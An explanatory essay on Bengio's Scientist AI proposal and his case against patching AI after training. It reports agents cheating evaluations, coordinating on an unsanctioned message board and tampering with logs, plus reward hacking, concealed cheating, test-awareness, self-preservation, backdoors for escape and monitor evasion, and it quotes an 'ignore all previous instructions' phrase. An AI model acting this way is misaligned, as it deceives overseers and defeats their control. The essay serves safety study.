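# Bengio's safe-by-design argument: building safety into AI rather than patching it afterward

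## What Bengio argues and where the argument came from

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Since 2023 he has argued that developers cannot rely on patching to make powerful AI agents safe. Patching means correcting a trained model's behaviour with filters, monitors or further training on approved answers. Bengio wants systems that are safe by design, meaning that their safety comes from their training objective, data and structure. His proposed design is Scientist AI, built around a Predictor that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, is developing it.

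The argument runs as follows:

1. Today's training gives AI agents goals that nobody chose.
2. Patching gives no assurance that those goals are gone.
3. The possible harm is so great that going without such assurance is unacceptable.
4. A training method that creates no such goals is feasible.
5. So researchers should build AI with that method.

Bengio made each of these points in April 2026 in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He told Wiblin that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that patching will fail. He compared patching to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing, and he sees no strong assurance, let alone a mathematical one, that the cat will catch it.

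The lack of assurance that AI is safe becomes a reason to change course only when the stakes are considered. Bengio would not accept even "a 1% chance of something going really, really bad". A year earlier, he and twelve co-authors had made the point more formally in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They invoked the precautionary principle that people should evaluate a risk before taking it when the harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They added that many surveyed machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%.

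Scientist AI has to meet the same standard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, so some risk remains. The stakes alone are therefore not enough to decide which kind of AI to build. They do support a modest conclusion that Bengio also drew in the interview, which is that researchers should try several approaches and that this one deserves a serious attempt. A stronger conclusion, that companies should drop their present methods and build this instead, depends far more on feasibility. Bengio told Wiblin he was convinced that a path exists, that it would take less than a decade, and that developers could follow it with most of the tools they already use.

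### Where the unchosen goals come from

Developers train a large language model in two stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict human-written text and picks up most of its knowledge. Then, in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, developers reward some behaviour and adjust the network step by step to make that behaviour more likely.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes three uses of reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for correct answers that they can check, which teaches it to reason in writing before it answers. They reward it for completing tasks with software tools or with people, which makes it an agent, a system that chooses actions in the world to reach goals. They also reward it for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that a model trained to predict their ratings scores highly. This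 third use, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main ways of patching a model.

Bengio thinks both stages produce implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. People wrote the pretraining text while pursuing their own goals, including staying alive, and a model that reproduces the patterns in the text also reproduces some of those goals. Reinforcement learning adds more goals. Raters reward what they like without specifying what that is, and a model can earn their approval by flattering them or keeping them uninformed. Staying in operation also helps with nearly any task, so a system that has learned to complete tasks may act to avoid replacement even though nobody gave it that aim. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded,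 and he makes no claim about consciousness.

Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on pretraining, when companies spend enormous effort turning models into proactive agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worried about both. He pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain by rewards but easy to explain by imitation, since people protect their own kind. He later relied more on rewards to explain a related case, writing in the September 2026 post that agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate.

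If the unchosen goals came only from reinforcement learning, a developer could skip that stage and use the pretrained model unchanged. Bengio thinks imitation also produces them, so his design also has to change how the system learns from text.

### The Bayesian posterior

In place of imitation and reward, Bengio proposes to train a system toward the Bayesian posterior: the probabilities one should assign after updating prior beliefs on the available data. A small example:

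- Before any toss: a bag holds nine fair coins and one with two heads, so a coin picked blind has a 10% chance of being the two-headed one.
- After three heads in a row: that chance is (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 47%.

The 1/8 is the chance that a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian keeps both theories and weights each one's prediction by its probability. The chance of heads is then 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 74%. Someone who used only the more likely theory, that the coin is fair, would say 50%.

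Bengio made his case for caution in *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post. Many theories can fit the same data, but he wrote that present training methods may leave a network relying on just one, which may be wrong. A system that took all the plausible theories into account would detect when some of them predicted that an action would end badly, and could then avoid that action. Nobody can do the exact calculation for anything as large as the world, so he proposed training large neural networks to approximate it.

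### From AI that never acts to agents on an honest base

Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings about AI because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. The release of ChatGPT made it impossible for him to keep doing so.

The 2023 post was among the first results. Bengio modelled his "AI Scientist" on a pure theorist who reads everything, performs no experiments and only proposes explanations. If such a system could deliver the benefits of AI, people could have them without solving the alignment problem of making an AI system's goals match what humans want. The idea also led him to suggest banning powerful autonomous systems that act in the world "unless proven safe". He conceded that having a safe method for building AI does not stop anyone from using an unsafe one, and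 he looked to regulation and international agreements to prevent that.

Bengio was more open to agents in the post than the ban suggests. He described a second network, the "AI Agent", that would learn to answer questions with the AI Scientist as its only teacher. It could direct actions if given a goal and a stream of sensor readings. He also proposed a check on other AI systems, now called a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an action will cause major harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by humans.

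In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave the proposal its present name, Scientist AI, and argued against building generalist agents, systems that plan and act on their own across almost all the tasks that humans can perform. In their view, AI research had copied both intelligence and agency from humans, but a system needs only intelligence to generate scientific hypotheses or help design experiments. They wanted Scientist AI to speed up human research and help build superintelligent AI more safely. They also proposed using it as a guardrail for powerful agents, in case society built them despite the danger.

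Within months Bengio was presenting non-agentic AI as a first step. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, he described a possible path toward safe agents. His launch announcement, *Introducing LawZero*, ended with the aim of designing such agents on a trustworthy foundation. By April 2026 this had become the next item in the research programme after the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one can ask an honest Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on the answers. Wiblin recalled that critics had once raised this possibility as an objection to the plan, saying that an oracle was too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now proposes to turn the oracle into an agent himself while preserving the safety guarantees.

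So his public advice changed from not building agents to building them on an honest base. He attributes part of the change to how he had communicated the idea, and the earlier texts partly support this. But he also gave a practical reason, that people are demanding and building agents, and he described the work on agents as recent. He still wants the base to be a Predictor without goals, and he still opposes training it with rewards for the effects of its answers. He still does not accept the kind of agents that companies build today.

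AI that never acts was attractive because developers would not have to solve the alignment problem, but an agent brings part of that problem back. Bengio himself warned that if developers train the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail, and it becomes much smarter than the guardrail, it can find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. The 2026 proof does not settle this, since Bengio and colleagues confine it to the Predictor, though they leave open its use inside an agentic system.

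### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, out of Mila, the AI research institute he founded. According to the launch post, LawZero's purpose is to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, in response to signs of deception and self-preservation in leading models.

LawZero's first funding was philanthropic. It had US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million by the time it received a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero also credits Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the charity Founders Pledge for funding. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but did not say how much.

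Government funding then changed the scale of the project. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) records that the two countries had named LawZero's work as a possible field of cooperation. On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that they had committed up to C$300 million. That figure is a maximum, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported the full sum as secured. A few weeks later Bengio gave a figure of more than $200 million, which fits if he meant US dollars. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero is setting up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

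Bengio set up LawZero as a nonprofit because he thinks commercial pressure pushes companies to release models quickly at the expense of safety, and that an organisation without shareholders escapes this pressure. LawZero has also said, as BetaKit reported, that the structure insulates it from government pressure. That claim is harder to maintain now that two governments have promised it several times what it had raised from donors in its first months. The governments also have their own aims. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the funding as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity", and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026), on his November meeting with his German counterpart, listed LawZero next to support for Cohere, a commercial AI company. None of this shows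 that the funders have interfered with the research, but the independence LawZero can point to is mainly from the market.

### The appeal to company staff

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter in *Transformer*, an AI news publication, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that those who truly put safety first should leave the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he had said that these companies admit to catastrophic risks yet offer "no convincing technical solutions".

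In the letter, Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. Their chief executives often speak about the danger but, in his view, do too little about it. He rejects the argument that a company must build such AI before China or a less scrupulous American rival does, because he thinks nobody is ready to build it safely. He also does not expect sufficient regulation in time. He says LawZero has a plan to raise billions more but lacks time and people.

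The letter is therefore a recruitment appeal as well as a moral one, and Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, because insiders see far more than the public does and have far greater resources for changing things. The strength of those reasons depends largely on whether Scientist AI works. If it does, a researcher who moves to LawZero or a similar group brings a safer kind of AI closer. If it fails or comes too late, the companies will have gone on building agents with fewer cautious people on staff. Even Bengio's near-term plan needs some of those people to stay, because he wants the guardrail to check agents the companies have already built, and somebody there has to install it and keep it switched on.

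## Why Bengio thinks after-the-fact fixes cannot be relied on

A developer who patches a model has to notice the unwanted behaviour, train it away and then check that it is gone. Bengio's doubts are mostly about the checking, and they rest on his account of how the behaviour arises, which he set out in September 2026 after a run of serious incidents involving AI agents.

### How training produces goals nobody chose

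In Bengio's account, a model picks up human aims, such as staying alive, by imitating text. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in software, because software can run as many copies at once and pass information between them quickly.

This part is hard to test, because people have done nearly everything, so one can attribute almost any misbehaviour to imitation. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. In SFT, developers train a pretrained model further on example answers. The finding surprised the team, which did not extend it to other models. It fits Bengio's view that the early stages matter. But SFT on approved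 answers is itself a form of patching, so a defender of patching can cite the same result.

The second source of unchosen goals is reward for outcomes. Bengio points out that after training, a system trained this way keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task, happens because nobody can fully describe what they want. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to drafting a law, where people with enough at stake will look for a way to satisfy its letter and evade its spirit. A larger model that has trained for longer is better at searching for loopholes, so it finds smaller ones. Bengio therefore suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in their place.

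The surest way for an AI to collect reward is to take control of whatever provides it, which researchers call reward tampering, and then prevent anyone from taking that control back. Staying in operation and gaining control are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any other goal.

A perfectly written goal would not be enough either. A model can learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing, but different behaviour once people use the model. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, is especially hard to patch because, by definition, the model passed the developer's tests.

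The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is strong evidence for the part of Bengio's argument about outcomes. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary under the same title that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. About 1,200 of them, running in separate sandboxes, used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

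Nobody at OpenAI chose that goal, so the episode supports the claim that present training produces goals nobody chose. It shows less about patching, because only one company's safeguards failed and better ones might have held. The cause is also disputable. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to the recent incidents, considers whether agents cheat because the legitimate route to their goal is blocked. It concludes that reward hacking explains the Hugging Face case at least as well, and that the evidence so far fits both explanations. The two suggest different fixes. If agents cheat because the legitimate route is blocked, a developer can help by giving them an honest way out of an impossible task. The same analysis finds that faulty test set-ups and unclear permissions are enough to explain some other incidents, at Anthropic and at the British government's AI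 Security Institute.

Incident counts are weaker evidence. Common Dreams reported a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience in which AI systems schemed against users nearly five times as often as in the previous October. The study drew its cases from posts on X, and the number of posts would also rise if more people used agents or started looking for misbehaviour.

Finally, developers reward a model for winning approval, which it can do by flattering or misleading its raters. Bengio notes that flattery has had tragic consequences when a model confirmed somebody's false beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested a similar mechanism. The researchers rewarded a model only for how far it shifted a listener's beliefs, and it used several dishonest strategies more. They then measured how 42 persuasion strategies related to the size of the shift,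 using cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and a second model as a stubborn listener. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies associated with the largest shifts. Several honest strategies also worked, so the model did not have to lie to earn the reward, but the reward gave it no reason to prefer honesty.

### What a penalty teaches

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* gives the basic objection to the obvious fix of penalising bad behaviour, which is that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same within the training process as a penalty for getting caught.

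Baum, Bengio and Metger (2026) analysed the objection in terms of incentives in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. An agent gains reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking the rule still yields more reward on average, training favours breaking it. The agent then treats safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. More training can make this worse because it also makes the agent better at evading the monitor.

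How often this happens depends on the payoffs and the detection rates, and Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, worked out some of the conditions in a simple mathematical model. In an invented example, completing a task earns 1 point. Cheating always completes the task, but the effort subtracts 0.1 points, and concealing the cheat subtracts another 0.1. Without a penalty, open cheating earns 0.9. The developer then introduces a 1-point penalty for every cheat the monitor catches, and the monitor catches half of the open cheats and a tenth of the concealed ones. Open cheating now earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, while concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

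| Task | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Honest work |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Concealed cheating |
| Impossible | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Concealed cheating |

So the same fine repairs behaviour on easy tasks and drives it underground on the others. To deter concealed cheating on the impossible task, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of it, and that figure approaches 100% as cheating and concealment get cheaper. (A larger fine would lower it, but would also punish honest work more heavily whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.)

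Hochberg also found two measures that do not always favour concealment. A developer can withhold the reward for cheating instead of only adding a penalty, and can reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In the example, a reward of 0.75 for such a report would make it more rewarding than concealed cheating. A company could adopt both measures without giving up reinforcement learning. They count against any claim that reward training can only hide misbehaviour, but they do not refute Bengio's weaker claim that nobody has assurance it will do better.

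Reinforcement learning can also distort the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which makes reading that reasoning a less reliable way to catch concealed cheating. As training went on, models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) increasingly produced justifications for behaviour that contradicted their own written principles. Baum and his co-authors argue that reward can favour such reasoning even when it is not based directly on the reasoning.

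However, a simple fix worked in one experiment. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) put seven models in a situation where a test contradicted the specification they had to follow. Five of them cheated, in 88% of the relevant episodes, often calling the tests "the source of truth". After the researchers added one sentence stating which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The other two models, both versions of Claude, had followed the specification without the added sentence.

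Much of the behaviour that looked like evidence of a hidden goal was apparently a guess about which instruction took priority. This makes misbehaviour weaker evidence that an AI has goals nobody chose for it. The finding is less useful to a developer who has to foresee every conflict between instructions before an agent encounters it, although the two Claude models suggest that training can provide a good default.

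### Whether good behaviour carries over

The evidence so far concerns misbehaviour that someone could measure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems recognise when they are being tested and behave differently to pass. He presumes they do this out of self-preservation. Developers may therefore add their patches and "think everything is fine and not really know".

The worry does not depend on that presumption. Baum and his co-authors point out that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules in the first and ignore them in the second. It may explain a rule perfectly when a user asks and break it while working. Researchers at OpenAI report that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, which could contribute to this behavior. They call it reward-seeking when a model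 acts on such beliefs, whether approval is its final goal or a way to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind would be far more dangerous, and good scores would not distinguish it from the first.

Some people inside the AI companies share part of this concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was giving an informed judgement rather than reporting an experiment, but he has little reason to disparage his own company's methods.

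### Monitors and successors

Developers who cannot be sure what training has done to a model can still monitor it, but Bengio thinks companies face a dilemma in choosing the monitor. They can use a small network trained to recognise certain harms, but an agent smarter than its monitor may find inputs that the monitor misjudges. Or they can use a full-scale language model, which roughly doubles the cost and is open to the same distrust as the agent because it comes out of the same kind of training. Bengio compares it to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. As an example, Wiblin said that, from his reading of Anthropic's documents, the company had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. Anthropic had found Mythos better at the job than the alternatives, but it is unclear why a company that does not trust a model to act should trust it as a monitor.

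The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it sounds, because a monitor only has to match the agent at spotting harm. Bengio relies on this himself when he says his guardrail would need less computing power than the agent it checks because its job is more specialised. The second half depends on whether an agent and its monitor would fail together. Two copies of a model that share no goals across conversations might still catch each other's errors, but it would be rash to count on that after 1,200 agents that should have been isolated ended up cooperating through a message board.

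A failed fix could do even more harm when AI systems help design their successors. Bengio fears that a deceptive system could hide weaknesses, called backdoors, in code too long and complicated for people to read in full, and that later systems could use them to escape control. A patch that failed unnoticed in one generation would then affect the next, and developers might have no trustworthy system left to help them look for the damage. His main request to the companies is not to use an untrusted AI to design the next one.

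### How much risk is too much

These arguments do not prove that patching will fail, and Bengio does not say they do. Wiblin thinks it more likely than not that the companies' methods will prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but he too finds those odds unacceptable. Bengio declines to give a probability of catastrophe because, he says, nobody has the data to calculate one, and he objects to even a 1% chance. As systems approach superintelligence, he wants something like 99.999% confidence that they will not deceive people. Wiblin would settle for about 99%, since capable AI could also reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that his figure covered only deceptive behaviour. Wiblin's point still stands, because waiting for the last fraction of a percent could leave people exposed for longer to disasters that AI could prevent.

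Wiblin also explained why most people entering technical AI safety work on patching. If reckless practices now create a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing the worst of them lowers it to 10%, those fixes reduce the risk by 40 percentage points. Going from 10% to 0% with a much safer design reduces it by only 10 more.

Bengio replied that going from 10% to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. This is true but irrelevant, because the expected loss depends on the probability, not its logarithm. He made a better point when he said that the approaches do not exclude each other, and that a serious attempt at a second one would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. A researcher choosing between them should consider how much one more person would add to each. If most of the field is already trying to reduce the risk from 50% to 10%, one more researcher may add little there,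 while a new approach with a one-in-five chance of removing the remaining 10% would reduce the risk by an expected two percentage points.

The 10% is uncertain. If patches sometimes hide problems, developers could believe they had reached 10% when the true figure was 30%, and a safer design would be worth three times as much as they thought. It also matters whether the 10% covers the whole future or one generation of models. Five generations at 10% each would give a 41% chance of at least one disaster. Baum and his co-authors have this in mind when they warn of a game in which even one loss may be too many.

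In the summary of the interview, Wiblin reports critics' worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. On cost, Bengio answers that his method changes the training objective and how the data is presented, but can reuse nearly everything else, including the network architectures and any improvements the companies make to them. Training a full-scale model from scratch would still cost billions of dollars, which he expects companies, governments or philanthropists to provide once smaller models have shown that the idea works.

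Bengio thinks attention may be scarcer than money, because the companies are so focused on small improvements to their current approach that they hardly consider another. Wiblin added that a leading company would fall behind its main rival if it moved a fifth of its staff to an experiment that failed, but suggested that a company already behind might have more reason to take the risk. Bengio preferred a coalition of governments, which would want safety as a public good.

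Bengio wants a plan that yields something useful whenever time runs out. The first step would be a stopgap guardrail for existing agents, perhaps made by fine-tuning an existing model. The full system, with its guarantees, would come later. He said in April 2026 that the agent version might take years.

The fast version, however, gives up much of what made the proposal attractive. Bengio acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model loses the mathematical guarantee. It also starts from a network that has already learned by imitation, which he considers one of the two sources of goals nobody chose. He would rather start with a model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which removes the other source. Even so, this version patches twice, first by training a finished model further and then by using it to filter somebody else's agent. The difference from the companies' patches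 would be the honesty of the model doing the checking, and Bengio hopes to show by experiment that this honesty improves as fine-tuning continues.

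## How Scientist AI is meant to be safe by construction

Developers would train the full version of Scientist AI from scratch instead of adapting an existing model. They could use the same text that companies train on today, but would first relabel it to separate what is true from what somebody merely said.

### From a sentence to a probability

If a web page said that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to predict those words. In Bengio's design, software first rewrites the sentence as a record that a particular source made the claim on a particular date. This step is called contextualization, and the resulting record is called a communication act. The record is true even though the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the same point about Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although he was wrong.

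Bengio and colleagues use a different form, called factual syntax, for statements about the world. In the data, direct measurements, computer program outputs and proven theorems take this form. Everything else, including opinions and greetings, appears as a communication act.

"The Earth is flat" can also appear in factual syntax, but only as a latent variable, a statement whose truth the system has to infer because the data does not supply it. Whenever training presents somebody's claim, the system must treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why it was made, and give that explanation a probability. It also weighs other explanations, such as a group of people sharing a false belief.

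Repetition alone should not change the Predictor's answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Predictor gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. Members of a society devoted to the claim would post it whether or not it was true, so a thousand of their posts leave the figure at 1%. A careful surveyor would report the claim with 90% probability if it were true and 1% if it were false, so one report from the surveyor raises the figure to (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 48%.

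In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected that today's models do not say the Earth is flat either, even though plenty of people do. Bengio agreed that they mostly reject conspiracy theories, but said they still reproduce errors that most people share, such as discriminatory biases. These common errors would test contextualization much better than the flat Earth does, and the test would be harder because fewer sources contradict them.

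Wiblin also expected people trained in the humanities to be alarmed by a database of verified facts. Bengio replied that a few mistakes in it would do little harm, and that engineers could classify whole sources instead of judging each statement. The verified facts are mainly meant to teach the system what factual syntax means, so that people can later use that syntax to ask about psychology or politics, where almost all the data consists of communication acts.

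A lot therefore depends on whether that meaning carries over from theorems to politics. Bengio told Wiblin that if it did not, the system would give unconfident answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. A worse possibility is that factual syntax might come to mean something like "what reputable sources agree on", and the system would then give confident answers to the wrong question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee the intended meaning. They expect the system to learn the intended meaning because it explains more of the data, and they suggest testing this with pairs of statements that differ only in form. They have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not yet given a finished algorithm for it.

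### How the Explainer helps

The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can work through intermediate statements that another component, the Explainer, proposes. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will treat a lung disease, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the drug reaches the lungs". With invented figures, the Predictor might give:

- a 60% chance that the drug reaches the lungs;
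- a 50% chance that it works if it does;
- a 5% chance that it works if it does not.

The answer is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. If the probabilities were perfectly consistent, every choice of intermediate statement would give the same answer. A neural network's probabilities are only roughly consistent, so a well-chosen statement can improve the estimate, much as a proof sketch makes it easier to judge whether a theorem is true. The system can average over several sets of statements, and the user can read these statements.

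Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer does not have to be neutral, because the Predictor scores whatever it proposes. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison works better for false statements than for omissions. If the Explainer leaves out the most important consideration, the Predictor can score everything else correctly and still give a poor answer.

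### What training may not reward

Contextualization is meant to stop the system from imitating people's goals, and consequence invariance is meant to stop training from giving it other goals. Consequence invariance requires that training never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. Training may only check how well the answers fit a fixed set of past data.

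LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Bengio thinks earlier work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, ran into this problem by assuming that developers would reward an oracle for accurate future predictions. Such an oracle could gain by lying now to obtain more computing power, or by making the world simpler to predict, as it would be without people.

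The rule forbids more than reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer releases two versions of the Predictor and keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. Those forecasts may have come true because they changed what people did, so the developer has selected for influence without adjusting either network. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to choose between versions using the fixed data alone. The Predictor is still allowed to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can also add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

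Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that economic competition can also select predictors that influence outcomes. No training rule can remove this pressure, because customers can choose between rival Predictors by their results even when a developer follows consequence invariance exactly.

### Deciding what to release

The Scaffold is ordinary, inspectable code that puts questions to the Predictor and decides what the user sees. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Scaffold then takes these steps:

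1. It asks the Predictor how likely the statement is to be true. The answer is 55%.
2. It asks how likely harm is if the user receives that figure. The answer is 30%.
3. It asks how likely the same harm is if the user receives nothing.
4. It compares the two risks, finds the increase too large and returns "noprediction".

LawZero gives no figure for the third step, though the outcome depends on it. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds. The odds of harm are its probability divided by the probability of no harm, and the guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold. Some invented baselines show the effect:

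| Risk if the user gets the answer | Risk if the user gets nothing | The answer multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 8.1 |
| 30% | 29% | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 10 |

If the baseline is 29%, perhaps because the recipe is already widely available in libraries, the answer adds almost nothing to the risk and the guardrail might let it through. In the last row, both risks are tiny, but the answer makes the harm ten times more likely, so the rule treats it more severely than the toxin recipe with a 5% baseline. This makes sense for catastrophes, which should be rare to begin with.

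The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't true when a doctor needs one in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. The risks from many answers, each below the threshold, could also add up to a serious risk, so a working system would need a limit on total risk.

A less obvious weakness is that the guardrail is the same Predictor answering a different question. This resembles Anthropic's use of Mythos to monitor Mythos, which puzzled Wiblin. If training has produced a Predictor that underestimates harm, the guardrail will underestimate it too. The guardrail can stop people from misusing honest answers, but it depends on training to make the Predictor honest.

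LawZero expects some familiar tricks for manipulating chatbots to fail on Scientist AI, though it says this needs more study. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system records only that someone wrote those words.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Some forecasts come true because they are released. If voters trust the system enough to back whichever candidate it names, it can name either one and be right. Bengio's answer is to have the Scaffold check whether a forecast is consistent, meaning that it would still be correct after its release. If several forecasts are consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. In the election example, though, any rule that names a candidate also picks the winner. People can at least see how that choice is made, and the Scaffold can decline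 to name a candidate.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without that care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% brings the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the Scaffold can release the forecast with the smallest error. Here that forecast is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low because the patient does not get the extra care. Hudson finds that a predictor optimised for accuracy would also forecast 70%, and that this forecast leads to the most deaths. The guardrail might not block it either, since the patient is no worse off than with no forecast.

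It would be better to ask the Predictor for both the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Hudson shows that a single predictor rewarded for accuracy still has an incentive to lie. It can exaggerate the risk with extra care so that the hospital withholds that care, because a 90% risk is easier to predict well than a 20% one. Hudson's remedy is to make several predictors compete so that one's gain is another's loss. Consequence invariance removes the incentive more directly, by never scoring the Predictor on what the hospital does next. However, Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting correct answers to such "what if" questions is still an open problem.

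Bengio and colleagues also formally define consequence invariance as the requirement that training treat equally likely futures alike. They illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in whichever direction the released forecast makes more likely. A Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because any upward push at 3 requires an equal downward push at −3. It can still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image, so the rule excludes many kinds of steering but not all.

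### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio wants developers to train the planned agent's policy together with the guardrail. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions likely to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal.

A policy trained separately could exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that searched through 10,000 harmful actions would find about ten that pass. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest of this kind is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. If one network serves as both policy and guardrail, developers can avoid optimising the policy in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The system would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and reject an action when that reliability was too low.

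This is a problem for the stopgap guardrail, because LawZero would control the guardrail but not the training of the agents it checks. Bengio replies that the guardrail would still gain time for the agent version, and that companies are more likely to adopt an add-on than to replace their systems. But the time it gains will shrink as agents get better at finding what the guardrail misses.

### Whether a Predictor is already an agent

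Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency in terms of a system's available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence. They want a system with a great deal of intelligence but few available actions and little goal-directedness. In their view, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while an ordinary classifier is not goal-directed.

Critics think this distinction is too sharp. A classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality would become a chess player, without any change to its network, as soon as somebody began playing the moves it rated highest.

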